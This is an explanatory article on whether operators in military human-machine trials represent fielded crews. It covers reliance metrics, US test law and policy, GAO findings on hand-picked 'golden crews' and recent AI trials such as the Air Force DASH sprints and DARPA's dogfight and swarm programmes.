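# Representativeness of operators in military human-machine trials

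## What is a representative operator, and why does it matter who takes part in a trial?

A military human-machine trial is a test in which people operate a machine while testers measure what the two achieve together. The machine may be an automated system, such as an autopilot, or an AI-enabled one, such as software that recognises vehicles in drone video. The result depends partly on who the people are. It usually has to apply to fielded crews, the people who will operate the system in service, with their real spread of aptitude, training and experience. Representative operators are trial participants whose relevant traits match those of the fielded crews closely enough for the results to apply to those crews. Trials often use someone else, called a surrogate operator, such as a test pilot, an instructor, a student or an engineer from the company that built the system.

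In a hypothetical case, a company builds an aid that draws a box around each vehicle in drone video and labels the vehicle military or civilian. An operator accepts or rejects each label. Four of the engineers who built the aid try it for two days on a test range, and an ordinary reconnaissance crew then uses the same software for a year.

The share of correct labels on a fixed set of video should be the same both times, because operators don't produce the labels. Almost every other measurement could change. The engineers know that the aid mistakes combine harvesters for artillery, so they check those labels, while the crew may take months to notice. The engineers can find every menu without looking, which makes them fast and probably makes the job feel light. But none of them has ever watched drone video through a night shift. By the tenth month the crew might have stopped checking labels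 at all, or might have learned the aid's weaknesses better than the engineers ever did. So the numbers of wrong labels accepted and correct labels rejected, the seconds spent on each vehicle and the effort that operators report could all differ, in directions that are not obvious in advance.

### What a trial has to decide

How much it matters who takes part in a trial depends on the decision the trial informs. Engineers run developmental tests while a system is still in development, to find out whether it works as designed and to fix its faults. The National Research Council's *Operational Testing and System Acquisition* (1998) counts component tests, simulation and engineering tests of whole systems as developmental testing. The decisions that follow are mostly technical, such as what to repair and whether the design is ready for the next stage.

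An operational test assesses whether military users can accomplish missions with a system under realistic conditions. In the United States, the main operational test is initial operational testing, which informs the decision to begin full-rate production of a major system. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024) includes "typical military users" in its definition of this testing. The National Research Council noted that the "system" in such a test covers the operators, their training and their tactics as well as the hardware. A weapon can therefore fail because its operators were poorly trained or, by the same logic, pass because they were unusually good.

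A military experiment tests what difference something makes, such as whether analysts find more vehicles with an aid than without it, or whether a crew of two would do better if one of them only checked labels. It helps people decide whether an idea deserves further work, and it may take place long before there is a product to buy.

These categories overlap. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) tells test teams that AI often requires them to engage with prototyping and experimentation. *Defense Business Systems (DBS)*, guidance from the US Defense Acquisition University, calls for actual operators to work through complete tasks in a controlled setting during some developmental tests. The Department of Defense also instructs its operational testers to make the most of results from contractors' tests and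 developmental tests, after scoring whether those results are fit for the purpose. A run that engineers carried out to debug the software can therefore become evidence about how crews will perform, and a choice of operator that did no harm in debugging may make that evidence seriously misleading.

Automated testing does not remove the need for representative operators. ITEA (2023), the journal of the International Test and Evaluation Association, describes automated software testing as essential to development but insufficient to establish operational effectiveness, which depends on representative users working in a representative setting.

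### Reliance, error and workload

Reliance is how far an operator acts on the machine's output. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. To rely on the machine appropriately, an operator must tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. Reliance differs from stated trust, since an operator can express great confidence in the machine and still check all of its output.

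*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) covers two common measures of reliance. Switch fraction is how often people drop their own first answer and adopt the machine's. Weight of advice is how far they shift towards the machine's answer on a continuous scale. An analyst who first counts 10 vehicles, sees the aid report 20 and settles on 15 has moved halfway, so the weight is 0.5. Both measures require people to answer before they see the advice, which isn't possible with many military aids because the advice is on the screen from the start. In that case testers can count how often people accept the advice, but they need separate rates for when the machine was right and when it was wrong.

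Suppose the aid in the invented case labels 200 vehicles in each trial, 160 correctly and 40 wrongly. Only two labels are possible, so rejecting a wrong one always gives the right answer.

| Invented results | Developers, two days | Ordinary crew, one year |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels accepted | 152 of 160 (95%) | 144 of 160 (90%) |
| Wrong labels accepted | 8 of 40 (20%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |
| All labels accepted | 160 of 200 (80%) | 164 of 200 (82%) |
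| Wrong final decisions | 16 of 200 (8%) | 36 of 200 (18%) |

The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong labels that the operator accepted, 20% for the developers and 50% for the crew. The under-reliance rate is the share of correct labels that the operator rejected, 5% for the developers and 10% for the crew. Overall acceptance is 80% for the developers and 82% for the crew, so a tester who looked only at that measure would conclude that the two groups used the aid in the same way. The aid alone is wrong 20% of the time. Checking by the developers reduces that to 8%, which would seem to justify keeping a human in the loop, but checking by the crew reduces it only to 18%, which gives little support for doing so.

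An operator error is an action, decision or omission that departs from what the task requires. The usual measure is an error rate, which is the number of errors divided by the number of opportunities to make one. Meister (1978), in *Human Factors in Operational System Testing*, a US Navy manual written for the Marine Corps, sorted almost all measures of personnel performance into accuracy (or its reverse, errors), the duration of a response and the reaction time to an event. Meister added that such a measure is useful only when the tester ties it to a particular task and piece of equipment, such as distance from the target for a rifle. When operators use an AI aid, a count of wrong decisions combines cases where the operator accepted a wrong label, so that both the machine and the person erred, with cases where the operator overruled a correct one. Of the crew's 36 wrong decisions, 20 came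 from accepting wrong labels and 16 from overruling correct ones, and the two kinds of error would probably need different remedies.

Workload is the demand that a task places on an operator's limited capacity. Testers measure it with a questionnaire, with a second task that the operator does at the same time, or with physiological signals such as heart rate. Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025) reprints a ten-point scale that A. H. Roscoe developed for pilots. If it was not possible to complete the task, the pilot gives the worst rating, 10. If it was possible but the workload was not tolerable, the rating falls between 7 and 9. Lower numbers mean more spare capacity. Such a rating describes a task as one person experienced it, so another operator may rate the same task differently.

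The term "workload" can mislead. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, lists a measure called "workload" that refers to how much work the *system* can handle. A report could satisfy that line without any observation of how hard the operator was working. Measures in this area are unsettled more generally. The department's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes its own models and measures of human-autonomy teaming as not yet comprehensive or mature.

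### How participants differ from fielded crews

Job titles are a poor guide to who is representative. A test pilot who spent fifteen years flying for an airline may be a fair surrogate for an airline pilot, while one who went straight to test work may not be. Traits are a better guide, and at least four of them can vary independently.

Aptitude is a person's raw ability, such as general intelligence, mechanical skill or eyesight. Meister advised testers to choose people whose past performance was average, and preferably a group with a range of ability, over the most proficient people available. According to the manual, highly proficient operators make the system look more efficient than it will be with ordinary operators. They also compensate for its weak points, so testers are less likely to find them. The second effect seems worse, because testers who know that the crew was excellent can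 discount a good score, but they can't allow for a flaw they never noticed.

Experience with the task is what a person has learned from doing the same job with other equipment, for instance years spent judging aerial imagery. *Role and Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluations & Tests* (2025), civil aircraft guidance from the General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA), describes this experience as typically one of the most critical factors in choosing pilots, because it can affect errors and workload. Pilots with different amounts of experience may make different kinds of error, so a trial that uses only veterans could miss some kinds entirely. GAMA therefore recommends including some pilots near the minimum flight hours for the aircraft and some with more than 3,000 hours.

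The engineers in the invented case have inside knowledge of combine harvesters because they build them. Operators may need a long time to acquire that knowledge through use. The Department of Defense manual on AI requires testers to evaluate whether users can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. A developer is close to useless as a participant for that purpose, since much less of the system's behaviour is unexpected to them. Knowledge of the test plan causes a similar problem. GAMA advises against using a development test pilot who helped to design the aircraft or write the scenarios, and it defines a "naïve pilot" partly as one who does not know the plan. It also warns that even an ordinary crew may come to expect a particular failure alert if an instructor dwells on it during the pre-test briefing.

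Motivation is the hardest to define. Meister considered attitudes important but thought that testers could not specify them precisely, and suggested explaining to participants why their performance mattered. Developers presumably want their product to look good. A crew ordered to take part may want to go home or may suspect that the aid will replace them, and an operator who has used the old display for ten years may dislike anything unfamiliar. Participants can match the fielded crews on every item in a personnel file and still differ from them in motivation.

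A fifth difference is exposure, the amount of training and use an operator has had with the system when the testers take their measurements. An analyst with twenty years of experience has no exposure on the first morning with a new aid. Exposure needs separate treatment because, unlike aptitude, it depends heavily on the trial's schedule and increases as the operator gains practice. A trial can therefore recruit a perfectly representative crew and still measure only how that crew performs in its first week with the system.

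The invented case changes both the people and the exposure, so its results cannot show which produced the gap between 20% and 50%. Telling their effects apart would take at least one more group, such as an ordinary crew after two days.

Standards also differ on how much training participants should have. GAMA wants them to have sufficient training before a certification test, so that testers can rule out lack of training as the cause of any problem they see. In the National Academies' *Testing of Defense Systems in an Evolutionary Acquisition Environment* (2006), the standard for operational testing is training *equivalent* to what users would get in the field. The two standards agree if the armed service trains its crews well. If it does not, GAMA's standard makes it easier to identify problems with the design, while the National Academies' standard better predicts performance in service.

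### Representative for which question?

As that divergence illustrates, a group of operators is representative only relative to a question. If the question is whether the software crashes when two video feeds arrive at once, one crash settles it, whether an engineer or a corporal was at the keyboard. If the question is how often crews will accept a wrong label, the answer is a rate in a population, and engineers belong to a different population, so the same four people are no longer adequate. Faults in the interface lie somewhere between because of Meister's point about compensation, since the person who designed a confusing menu may never be confused by it.

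GAMA advises matching participants to the purpose of the test. A test of whether pilots understand cockpit labels benefits from pilots with different languages and cultures, while a test of whether they can reach the switches needs people of different sizes, whatever language they speak. GAMA's example order of preference for participants also roughly reverses as a project matures. During engineering development, development test pilots come first and operational pilots (those who fly for customers) come last, although GAMA moves operational pilots up if the aim is to check early assumptions about users. For certification tests, operational pilots come first and development test pilots last.

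Testing the wrong participants for the question produces an error that more testing does not remove. Random error comes from chance, such as which vehicles happened to drive past or who had slept badly. It raises results on some days and lowers them on others, so it tends to average out over more runs. Bias shifts results in the same direction every time. Selection bias arises when the people in a trial differ systematically from the people the result has to describe. If the four engineers labelled 20,000 vehicles instead of 200, the testers would know the engineers' over-reliance rate very precisely but would know little more about the crew's.

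Test planners have good tools for dealing with random error, but the tests required can be very expensive. The National Research Council gave the example of a planned purchase of 1,000 missiles that should come within lethal range of their targets at least 80% of the time. Estimating that rate to within 5 percentage points, with 90% confidence, would mean firing about 148 of them. Such a calculation helps planners decide how many missiles to fire, but not who should fire them.

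Chance also affects which crews take part. Three crews picked at random may all happen to be better than average. This is random error, since another draw could just as easily have produced three poor crews, but reducing it requires more crews rather than more runs by the same three.

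## What do the rules say about who must operate the system?

In the United States, the binding rules on who takes part in an operational test come from statutes and Department of Defense policy (instructions and manuals). Guidance, such as guidebooks, also covers the subject but is generally not binding, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025). The binding texts contain a broad standard for operators and one firm ban, but very little about how to pick a crew.

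### Typical users and trained operators

The U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* defines an operational test as a field test under realistic combat conditions, together with the evaluation of its results. The test's purpose is to find out whether an item is effective and suitable "for use in combat by typical military users". Section 139 creates a Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose Pentagon office oversees these tests.

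In that definition, the typical military users are the people who will use the weapon in combat, not necessarily the people in the test. Under a literal reading, Congress specified which population the result must describe but not who must take part in the test. A test with exceptional pilots could meet the definition if the testers could reliably estimate how ordinary pilots would do. They rarely can, so the natural way to meet the definition is to have typical users operate the system.

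The definition is still current. PolicyRisk's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, an online copy of section 139 updated in April 2026, has the same wording. Congress amended the section in 2025, but the changes concern the Director's duties, budget and access to test plans.

The main policy on these tests is the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98*, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024). Its glossary describes typical users as taking part in the test, but its procedures use other terms.

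| Text | Wording | Who the words describe |
|---|---|---|
| Section 139 | "typical military users" | People who will use the system in combat |
| Instruction, glossary | "typical military users" | People in the test |
| Instruction, operational tests in general | "trained operators" | People in the test |
| Instruction, initial operational tests | "trained operators" | People in the test |
| Instruction, operational assessments (earlier tests, often of an unfinished system) | "trained units", as far as possible | Units in the test |
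| Instruction, trials of business software before it goes live | "actual users" | People in the test |

A trained crew is not necessarily typical, especially if it is a squadron's best crew and has had months to prepare. An ordinary crew that is new to the equipment is typical but barely trained. A programme office could cite the procedures to justify sending its best crew, and anyone who objected could cite the glossary.

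The instruction defines neither word. Two days of lessons and six months of daily use might both count as training, and the instruction does not include the National Academies' standard that training should match what users would get in the field. It defines "operationally representative" for systems, threats, targets and environments, but not for people.

### The ban on contractors' employees

The firmest rule is section 4171 of the U.S. Code, which bars the system contractor's employees from involvement in the initial operational test of a major programme. The only exception is for employees who, under the Secretary of Defense's plans, will help to operate, maintain and support the system in combat. PolicyRisk's *Title 10, Armed Forces*, which reproduces a later release of the Code, still includes the ban.

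DoD Instruction 5000.98 extends the rule to operational tests of all the department's systems, whatever their size. It allows contractors' staff to take part only to the extent that they will have a role in real missions.

The heading of the statutory ban refers to impartiality, so its main aim is presumably to prevent conflicts of interest, but it also makes participants more representative. The exception allows a company mechanic who will maintain the aircraft in service to take part, because that mechanic belongs to the population the test must represent. The four engineers in the invented case could not label vehicles in an initial operational test of a major programme unless the company was also going to supply operators in combat. But the ban would not exclude a military test pilot, an instructor or the best reconnaissance crew in the service, since none of them works for the contractor.

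The ban also doesn't cover developmental tests, whose results can later count as operational evidence. The Department of Defense instruction specifies only one check for a test agency scoring those results, which is whether later hardware or software changes have affected data the agency had already accepted. It doesn't specify a similar check on who was operating the system, although an agency could add one to its own criteria.

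Under section 4171, an assessment based only on computer modelling, simulation or programme documents does not count as the initial operational test, so programmes can't simulate the crew instead of using real operators.

### AI systems: strict rules for data, none for choosing operators

DoD Manual 5000.101, the 2024 policy on AI-enabled and autonomous systems, requires testers to evaluate the human-machine team. They start with what the system, including its human, is supposed to do and what might prevent it from doing so. They must then evaluate usability, the confidence between user and system, and whether users receive adequate instructions and support. They must also examine how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions, including when it leaves its expected range of performance. The programme's overall test plan must include a strategy for evaluating human-machine teaming.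 The Department of Defense also calls for cognitive and physiological measurements of operators.

Most of these results depend heavily on who the user is. An instructor who teaches the course on a system can't show whether the instructions are clear to someone who has just finished the course. Yet the manual has no rule of its own on choosing operators. It refers testers to the general procedures in DoD Instruction 5000.98, which call for "trained operators".

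The manual is much stricter about test data. Testers must have an independent dataset that they keep from developers and that has no items in common with the training data, the validation data or the test data they share with developers. The dataset must be operationally representative, include kinds of examples that are new to the model and allow for erroneous inputs. The manual also suggests measuring how closely a dataset matches the real operating environment.

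The same reasoning applies to operators. An operator who helped tune the aid or has already seen the scenarios is much like a test image that was also in the training set, and both can make the system look better than it is. But the manual does not require an independent pool of operators or suggest a way to measure how closely the participants match fielded crews.

The manual also does not apply to reinforcement learning (training by trial and error towards a reward), generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) or "other advanced types of AI". The department intends to update it when test procedures for them mature. The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which developers train a model on labelled examples. It would probably cover the vehicle-labelling aid in the invented case, but it would not cover a language model that drafts plans for a commander. DoD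 Instruction 5000.98 still covers the language model, so the model's operators must be trained, but the manual's list of what to evaluate in a human-machine team does not apply.

The manual is harder to find because DoD Instruction 5000.98 gives the wrong number for it. The instruction calls it Manual 5000.97, but the department issued it as Manual 5000.101. The number 5000.97 belongs to an instruction on digital engineering.

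The department's two 2025 guidebooks on developmental testing, one for AI-enabled systems and one for autonomous systems, are guidance, so test teams can generally depart from their recommendations, including any about participants.

### What happened when the rule was clearer

The department's policy was plainer in the 1980s, when Directive 5000.3, its principal regulation on testing, stated that typical users should operate and maintain the system. GAO's *Weapons Testing* (1988) examined whether the operational tests of six major weapon systems had followed such rules. The six were an Army scout helicopter programme, the Aquila drone, the Tomahawk cruise missile, the Aegis air-defence system on a new destroyer, the Maverick missile, and LANTIRN, a navigation and targeting system for night flying.

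In *Weapons Testing*, Chelimsky (1988) told a congressional panel that the operators were not typical in four of the six tests, but did not name the systems. This was mainly because the services had drawn the operators from a pool with unusually high skill or experience. Testers call such hand-picked or specially prepared crews "golden crews". In four of the five tests where the question applied, the support staff were not all typical either, mostly because contractors helped with maintenance that they would not do in the field. According to Chelimsky, contractors' maintenance staff usually had better training and more experience with the system than military staff would have.

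In one test, the contractor's involvement went well beyond maintenance. Two of its data-collection technicians repeatedly interfered despite warnings from officials. At least once, someone from the contractor entered the crew area without permission and advised the crew during a mission. The Pentagon's Inspector General confirmed illegal conduct in the test. The Director's staff and consultants had been monitoring the test on site, and the Director had assured Congress after an earlier, similar case that this would not happen again.

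Even typical crews would not have guaranteed a representative result, because a test can give a crew advantages that no crew would have in combat. In five of the six tests, GAO found significant problems with how realistically the test stressed people. Some crews already knew the test range or the target area, others received cues that removed the surprise, and some tests did not demand the endurance that the mission would require.

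GAO concluded that operational tests had tended to make weapons look better than they were likely to be in combat. Golden crews would be expected to have this effect, but the review can't show how much they contributed, because the same tests also had weak simulated enemies, too little jamming and targets that were too easy to find. GAO counted a problem as significant if it could affect the conclusions, and it did not rerun any test with an ordinary crew. The sample was also small and not random. GAO chose six of ten eligible systems, partly because they had missions in common, and warned that the findings applied only to major conventional systems that had reached the full-production decision by the end of fiscal year 1987.

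GAO considered the law and the directives adequate and recommended no change to them, but it wanted the department to carry them out better. If a plain rule on typical users failed in four of six tests, better wording alone would probably not fix today's looser rule. Compliance depends heavily on whether someone outside the programme examines the choice of crew before the test and can object to it.

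### Who checks the choice of crew

That job falls mainly to the Director's office. Each test plan must list the resources for the test, including personnel, and describe the test's limitations and their likely effect on the evaluation. For programmes on the office's oversight list, the Director must approve the plan before testing begins. If the testers can't carry out the plan in full, the Director must agree to the changes. The test lead can go ahead without agreement only if the office's on-site representatives can't be reached, and must then inform the office as soon as possible. So testers can't simply substitute instructors if the plan specifies ordinary crews from an operational squadron, though they probably can use instructors if it specifies only "trained operators".

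The office now has far fewer people to read these plans. In May 2025 the Secretary of Defense ordered it to cut civilian staff and drop any function that the law did not require. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), the office's authorised civilian posts fell from 89 that month to 30 in June, then rose to 45 by January 2026. The number of programmes on its oversight list fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. The office had about three programmes per civilian post before the cuts and nearly four after the partial recovery. This ratio understates the change because the office took some programmes off the list, and their plans no longer need the Director's approval.

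Staff who assess individual programmes told GAO that they had been given more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They also said the cuts made it more likely that troops would receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls. A stoppage on a support contract disrupted access to test data for about two months. GAO studied the office's capacity rather than the choice of operators, so it is an inference that more golden crews will go unnoticed. The inference seems reasonable, because assessors need to know what an ordinary crew in that field looks like to notice that one is unusually good.

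Oversight is thinnest for the middle tier of acquisition, a faster route for prototypes and for systems that are nearly ready to field. The office received $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to expand its oversight of these programmes. By February 2026, only 15 of roughly 110 were on its oversight list, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Middle-tier programmes have an operational demonstration instead of an initial operational test. If the system will go straight into service, the testers must run the demonstration as if it were an initial operational test, with trained operators. If the programme will move to another acquisition route, the demonstration only has to support a preliminary evaluation. Some of the office's staff told GAO that the services might use the middle tier to avoid certain testing requirements.

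Typical users may also have little contact with a system before its operational test. In December 2025 GAO found that the department's test policies did not require testers to seek regular feedback from users on the middle tier or on the standard route for major systems, which together account for most spending on weapon systems. Programmes on the software route must have a user agreement, which commits users to continuous involvement and settles who decides whether the product is acceptable. Without user feedback, a programme may not learn until late how its users differ from its engineers. Feedback does not replace a representative sample, however, because a few enthusiastic users can give excellent advice on a menu without showing how often an average crew will misread it.

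The rules may soon change. In November 2025, a memorandum from the Secretary directed the department to reduce test oversight and streamline test requirements. Congress has partly countered this with its 2025 amendments, which require the Secretary to request enough money for the Director's office to do its job and allow the office to hire federally funded research centres to help with planning, monitoring and analysis. According to GAO, as of March 2026 the department also planned to revise its test policies. That revision responds to a recommendation about involving testers earlier and their access to digital models, so it may not change the wording on operators.

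### What remains for the tester to decide

The binding rules for an operational test set three main requirements. The operators must be trained, contractors' staff may not take part unless they will have a role once the system is in service, and the result must apply to typical military users. Each service's operational test agency decides almost everything else, including which units to approach, how many crews to use, whether to draw them at random or let a commander nominate them, and how long they practise. GAMA's guidance for civil aircraft, unlike these rules, recommends using operators with a range of experience.

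DoD Instruction 5000.98 could help outsiders judge those choices, because it requires unique identifiers for everything that the test data capture, including individuals. An analyst can use them to see whether errors came from the whole group or from one or two people, and to separate differences between operators from differences between runs. But the instruction does not list experience, aptitude or hours of practice among the details to record. Unless the tester adds them, the data may show that one operator accepted most of the wrong labels, but not whether that person was a novice or the most experienced operator in the trial.

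## Who takes part in recent trials, and why?

Armed services have published much more about the software in recent trials than about the people who operated it. One example is the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In each two-week sprint, teams of programmers write AI tools for air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons from a control post. The battle managers try the tools in a simulated war. The 805th Combat Training Squadron has hosted the sprints in Las Vegas since April 2025. In May 2026 it hosted MASH (M for "multi"), a larger event that joined tools for several tasks into one workflow.

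### Battle managers and programmers in one room

| Event | Task for the AI tools | Operators | Programming teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | List the possible actions against a target | US and Canadian air battle managers | 5 |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Match weapons to targets | US air battle managers | 7 |
| DASH 3, 2025 | Draw up complete plans | US, Canadian and British operators | 7 |
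| MASH, May 2026 | All three tasks in sequence | US Air Force and Space Force members | 7 |
| DASH, announced September 2026 | Not reported | Air Force battle managers in a crew led by a Space Force member | Not reported |

Neither the official articles on these events nor the press coverage includes the number of operators, their years of experience or how the Air Force chose them. The only clues are the people whom reporters and press officers quoted. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), for which a reporter watched part of DASH 2, includes comments from a captain in charge of standards and evaluations at an air control squadron, a staff sergeant and a senior airman, which is a junior enlisted rank. The group therefore had some mix of seniority, but three people who spoke to a reporter aren't a representative sample,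 and an officer whose job is to evaluate other crews is probably more skilled than most operators.

Nobody at DASH 1 could have had much exposure to the tools, because the programmers wrote much of the code during the sprint. Henley (2025), an Air Force press officer, writes in the official account *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* that the tools needed minimal training. The battle managers first worked through a scenario unaided, then through similar scenarios with the tools, and their average decision time fell to about a seventh of the unaided time. Practice on the first scenario may explain part of the gain, though probably not most of a sevenfold difference.

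In DASH 3, six companies and one military team built AI tools to produce plans that might combine a bomber's route with refuelling, reconnaissance and cyber support. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), the official account, reports that the best machine's plans were viable and tactically valid 97% of the time, compared with 48% for people's plans. The AI systems could produce a plan in under a minute, while people typically took around 19 minutes.

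These figures show that at least one tool could produce good plans very quickly in that scenario. That conclusion hardly depends on who the operators were, but the size of the gap depends both on the operators and on having picked the best machine. As a hypothetical example, if all seven tools were equally good, each producing valid plans 85% of the time, and assessors judged 30 plans from each, luck alone would raise the top score to about 93% on average. The real tools may also have differed a good deal. At DASH 2, one company's recommendations were valid only about 70% of the time, although a single fix to the algorithm would have raised that above 90%.

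The human score of 48% could be excellent or poor for a battle manager. The staff sergeant at DASH 2 told DefenseScoop that battle managers were having to consider ships, satellites and cyber weapons, and that he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems. If the DASH 3 operators had the same difficulty, their score partly reflects a gap in training. It might still be a fair estimate for fielded crews, who could well have the same gap. In that case, a few weeks of lessons might bring crews' scores closer to the machine's at little cost.

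The comparison also omits what matters most for a human-machine team: how many bad plans get through when a person checks the machine's output. DVIDS's account describes operators who began as sceptics and came to trust the AI during the sprint. One US lieutenant called some of its outputs "about 80% solutions" that gave the team a starting point. The account has no trust scores, no count of how many people changed their minds and no measure of whether they caught the missing 20%. Greater trust is less welcome when a tool is right 70% of the time than when it is right 97% of the time. Some of the enthusiasm might also fade as the novelty wears off.

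Programmers and operators worked closely together at these events. At DASH 2, the programmers often sat next to the battle managers during the 45-minute runs, and some went through the simulation while airmen instructed them. At MASH, the programmers sat directly behind the operators, whom the Air Force had asked to act as "expert evaluators" and look for flaws in the AI's logic, according to Henley in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*.

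This arrangement is close to ideal for building software, but it has several problems as a way of estimating how ordinary crews will perform, and they don't all bias the results in the same direction. An operator who can ask the developer why the tool ranked a destroyer above a bomber will probably catch errors that a crew alone would miss. Operators told to look for flaws will also check more than people trying to get through a shift. Both effects would make over-reliance look rarer than it will be in service. Operators may also be reluctant to criticise a tool in front of the person who wrote it, which could raise their stated trust and lower the workload they report. After two weeks of changes to suit these operators, the interface presumably fits them better than it fits anyone else.

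A captain at MASH said that a single tasking had taken the team 50 minutes to an hour a week earlier, and that with the tool they could complete five or six. By then the team had also had a week of practice, and programmers had spent that week fixing whatever the operators complained about. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management* (2026) appeared while the Air Force was still analysing its data, so it can't show how much the tool, the practice and the fixes each contributed to the speedup the captain described.

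In the operational test that Chelimsky described to Congress, a contractor's advice to a crew during a mission was a serious breach, but that kind of contact is the purpose of a sprint. It becomes a problem only if someone later treats the sprint's results as evidence of what crews can do alone.

The published record has the least detail on workload. *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), an article from the Department of War (the newer name of the Department of Defense), reports that the Air Force's 711th Human Performance Wing collected workload data at DASH 2, but includes no figures. ExecutiveGov, a trade news site, mentions workload data from the September 2026 sprint, again without figures. According to Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, operators and vendors in that sprint could see measurements of each run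 in real time. This feedback helps people improve the software, but a crew that can see its own score may well try harder than it would on an ordinary day.

### One fighter pilot, then test pilots

Trials of AI in air combat have used very few people, all of them highly trained. In August 2020 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) held the final of its AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest between AI programs that flew simulated F-16 fighters in close combat with guns. The winning program, from the company Heron Systems, then won all five fights against one human, an experienced F-16 pilot and graduate of the Air Force's Weapons School.

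Five fights against one pilot can't show how much pilots differ. Choosing an expert still strengthened the result, because a program that beats an expert five times in a row would presumably beat most ordinary pilots too. The conditions are a bigger concern than the choice of pilot. The pilot wore a virtual-reality headset and couldn't feel the aircraft move, and even an expert F-16 pilot can have little experience of flying that way. The program, meanwhile, received exact data on the positions of both aircraft.

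DARPA and the Air Force Test Pilot School then put such programs into a real aircraft, the X-62A, a modified F-16 that software can fly. AI first flew the X-62A in December 2022, and in 2023 it flew the aircraft in dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Test pilots sat in the X-62A throughout as safety pilots, ready to take over. These flights provide evidence about whether the software could manoeuvre safely near another aircraft, but little about how squadron pilots would rely on it. A safety pilot's job is to watch the software and intervene, so how quickly a safety pilot notices a fault is probably a poor guide to how quickly a pilot would notice it while also managing sensors, weapons and a radio.

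### A swarm and its two commanders

DARPA's swarm trials also had few operators, and in the best-documented case they came from the team that built the system. In the OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET) programme, teams sent small drones and ground robots through mock towns at army training sites to find coded tags representing hostile fighters, explosives, civilians and intelligence. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) analyses the final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021. One swarm commander at a time directed the robots through a virtual-reality headset, mainly by launching prepared plans and choosing tactics rather than by steering. Two members of the team took turns in this role, and both needed training on the swarm and its interface.

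Adams and colleagues measured the commanders' workload with sensors and self-ratings. The commanders wore the sensors during the mission, while an algorithm combined estimates of their cognitive, speech, auditory and physical load with a model of their visual load and repeatedly classified the total. It classified the commander as overloaded in 3.2% of 12,181 usable estimates. Adams also asked the commanders to rate their workload, stress or fatigue every ten minutes, as in earlier exercises. In an interview for Oregon State University's *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, Adams said that spikes of high workload lasted three to five minutes and typically came in very stressful situations, such as a day of 29-mile-an-hour winds. The commanders said afterwards that they had never felt unable to continue.

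Adams and colleagues answer the question in their title with a "Yes!", which is justified as a claim about what is possible. It does not establish that a typical sergeant could do the same. The sample has twelve thousand estimates but only two people. Members of the development team probably found the job easier than a newcomer would. However, they also had to cope with a prototype, poor communications and bad weather, and a finished product might be less demanding.

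A commander's workload also depends on who else is helping. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes a different OFFSET system, whose interface serves three roles: a commander who follows the situation, an operator who issues the tactics, and a "health engineer" who diagnoses faults in individual robots. The developers refined this interface over four years, drawing partly on their own experience at five field experiments. In Adams's team, one person had sole command, but colleagues charged batteries and set out the robots. A low workload figure for the commander therefore depends on a capable support crew, which an army unit may not have.

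### An army division tries its own software

The US Army has instead used a whole unit to try out Next Generation Command and Control, software that combines artillery, supply and intelligence data for commanders. In September 2025 the 4th Infantry Division began Ivy Sting, a series of exercises at Fort Carson, Colorado, in which its soldiers used a prototype in their own jobs. Choosing a whole unit brings in people testers would not have picked, including those who are slow with computers or would rather keep the old system. A series of exercises also gives soldiers more time with the prototype than a two-week sprint can.

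However, senior leaders chose the division, so it isn't a random sample of the Army. The first division to receive an important prototype also presumably gets more help from engineers than later ones will. The series is therefore weaker evidence about ordinary soldiers who don't get that help.

### Students and gamers

University laboratories often recruit the people who are easiest to reach. *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025) studied how to introduce operators to an AI partner in a reconnaissance task. The 60 participants were students and faculty at a university, aged 18 to 39. Each flew a simulated aircraft alongside one that the AI controlled, and tried to identify targets and their weapons without being shot down. Twenty participants first read a six-page document about the AI, 20 had a practice round with it, and 20 had neither.

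Participants had to play video games for at least an hour a week, or have done so in the past, and 55 of the 60 reported more than five hours. The main task was four rounds of four minutes, so most participants spent 16 minutes in total with the AI. After the last round, they filled in the NASA Task Load Index, a standard workload questionnaire. The top fifth earned a 25% bonus, an incentive that few reconnaissance crews have.

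Even these participants behaved very differently from one another. Some never gave the AI a command, while seven micromanaged it so heavily that they neglected their own aircraft. Bowers and colleagues suggest studying whether personality explains the micromanagement and whether the relevant traits are common in people who choose high-stakes careers, which a university sample can't show.

*Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Rauffet, 2021) describes an even narrower group. Twenty-two men aged 22 to 30, all from the same scientific diploma programme and experienced with video games, used a simulated swarm of drones to find and neutralise vehicles. They had 10 minutes of theory and 20 minutes of practice before a 20-minute scenario. Rauffet measured their workload from their pupils, their heartbeats and a rating they gave every 90 seconds.

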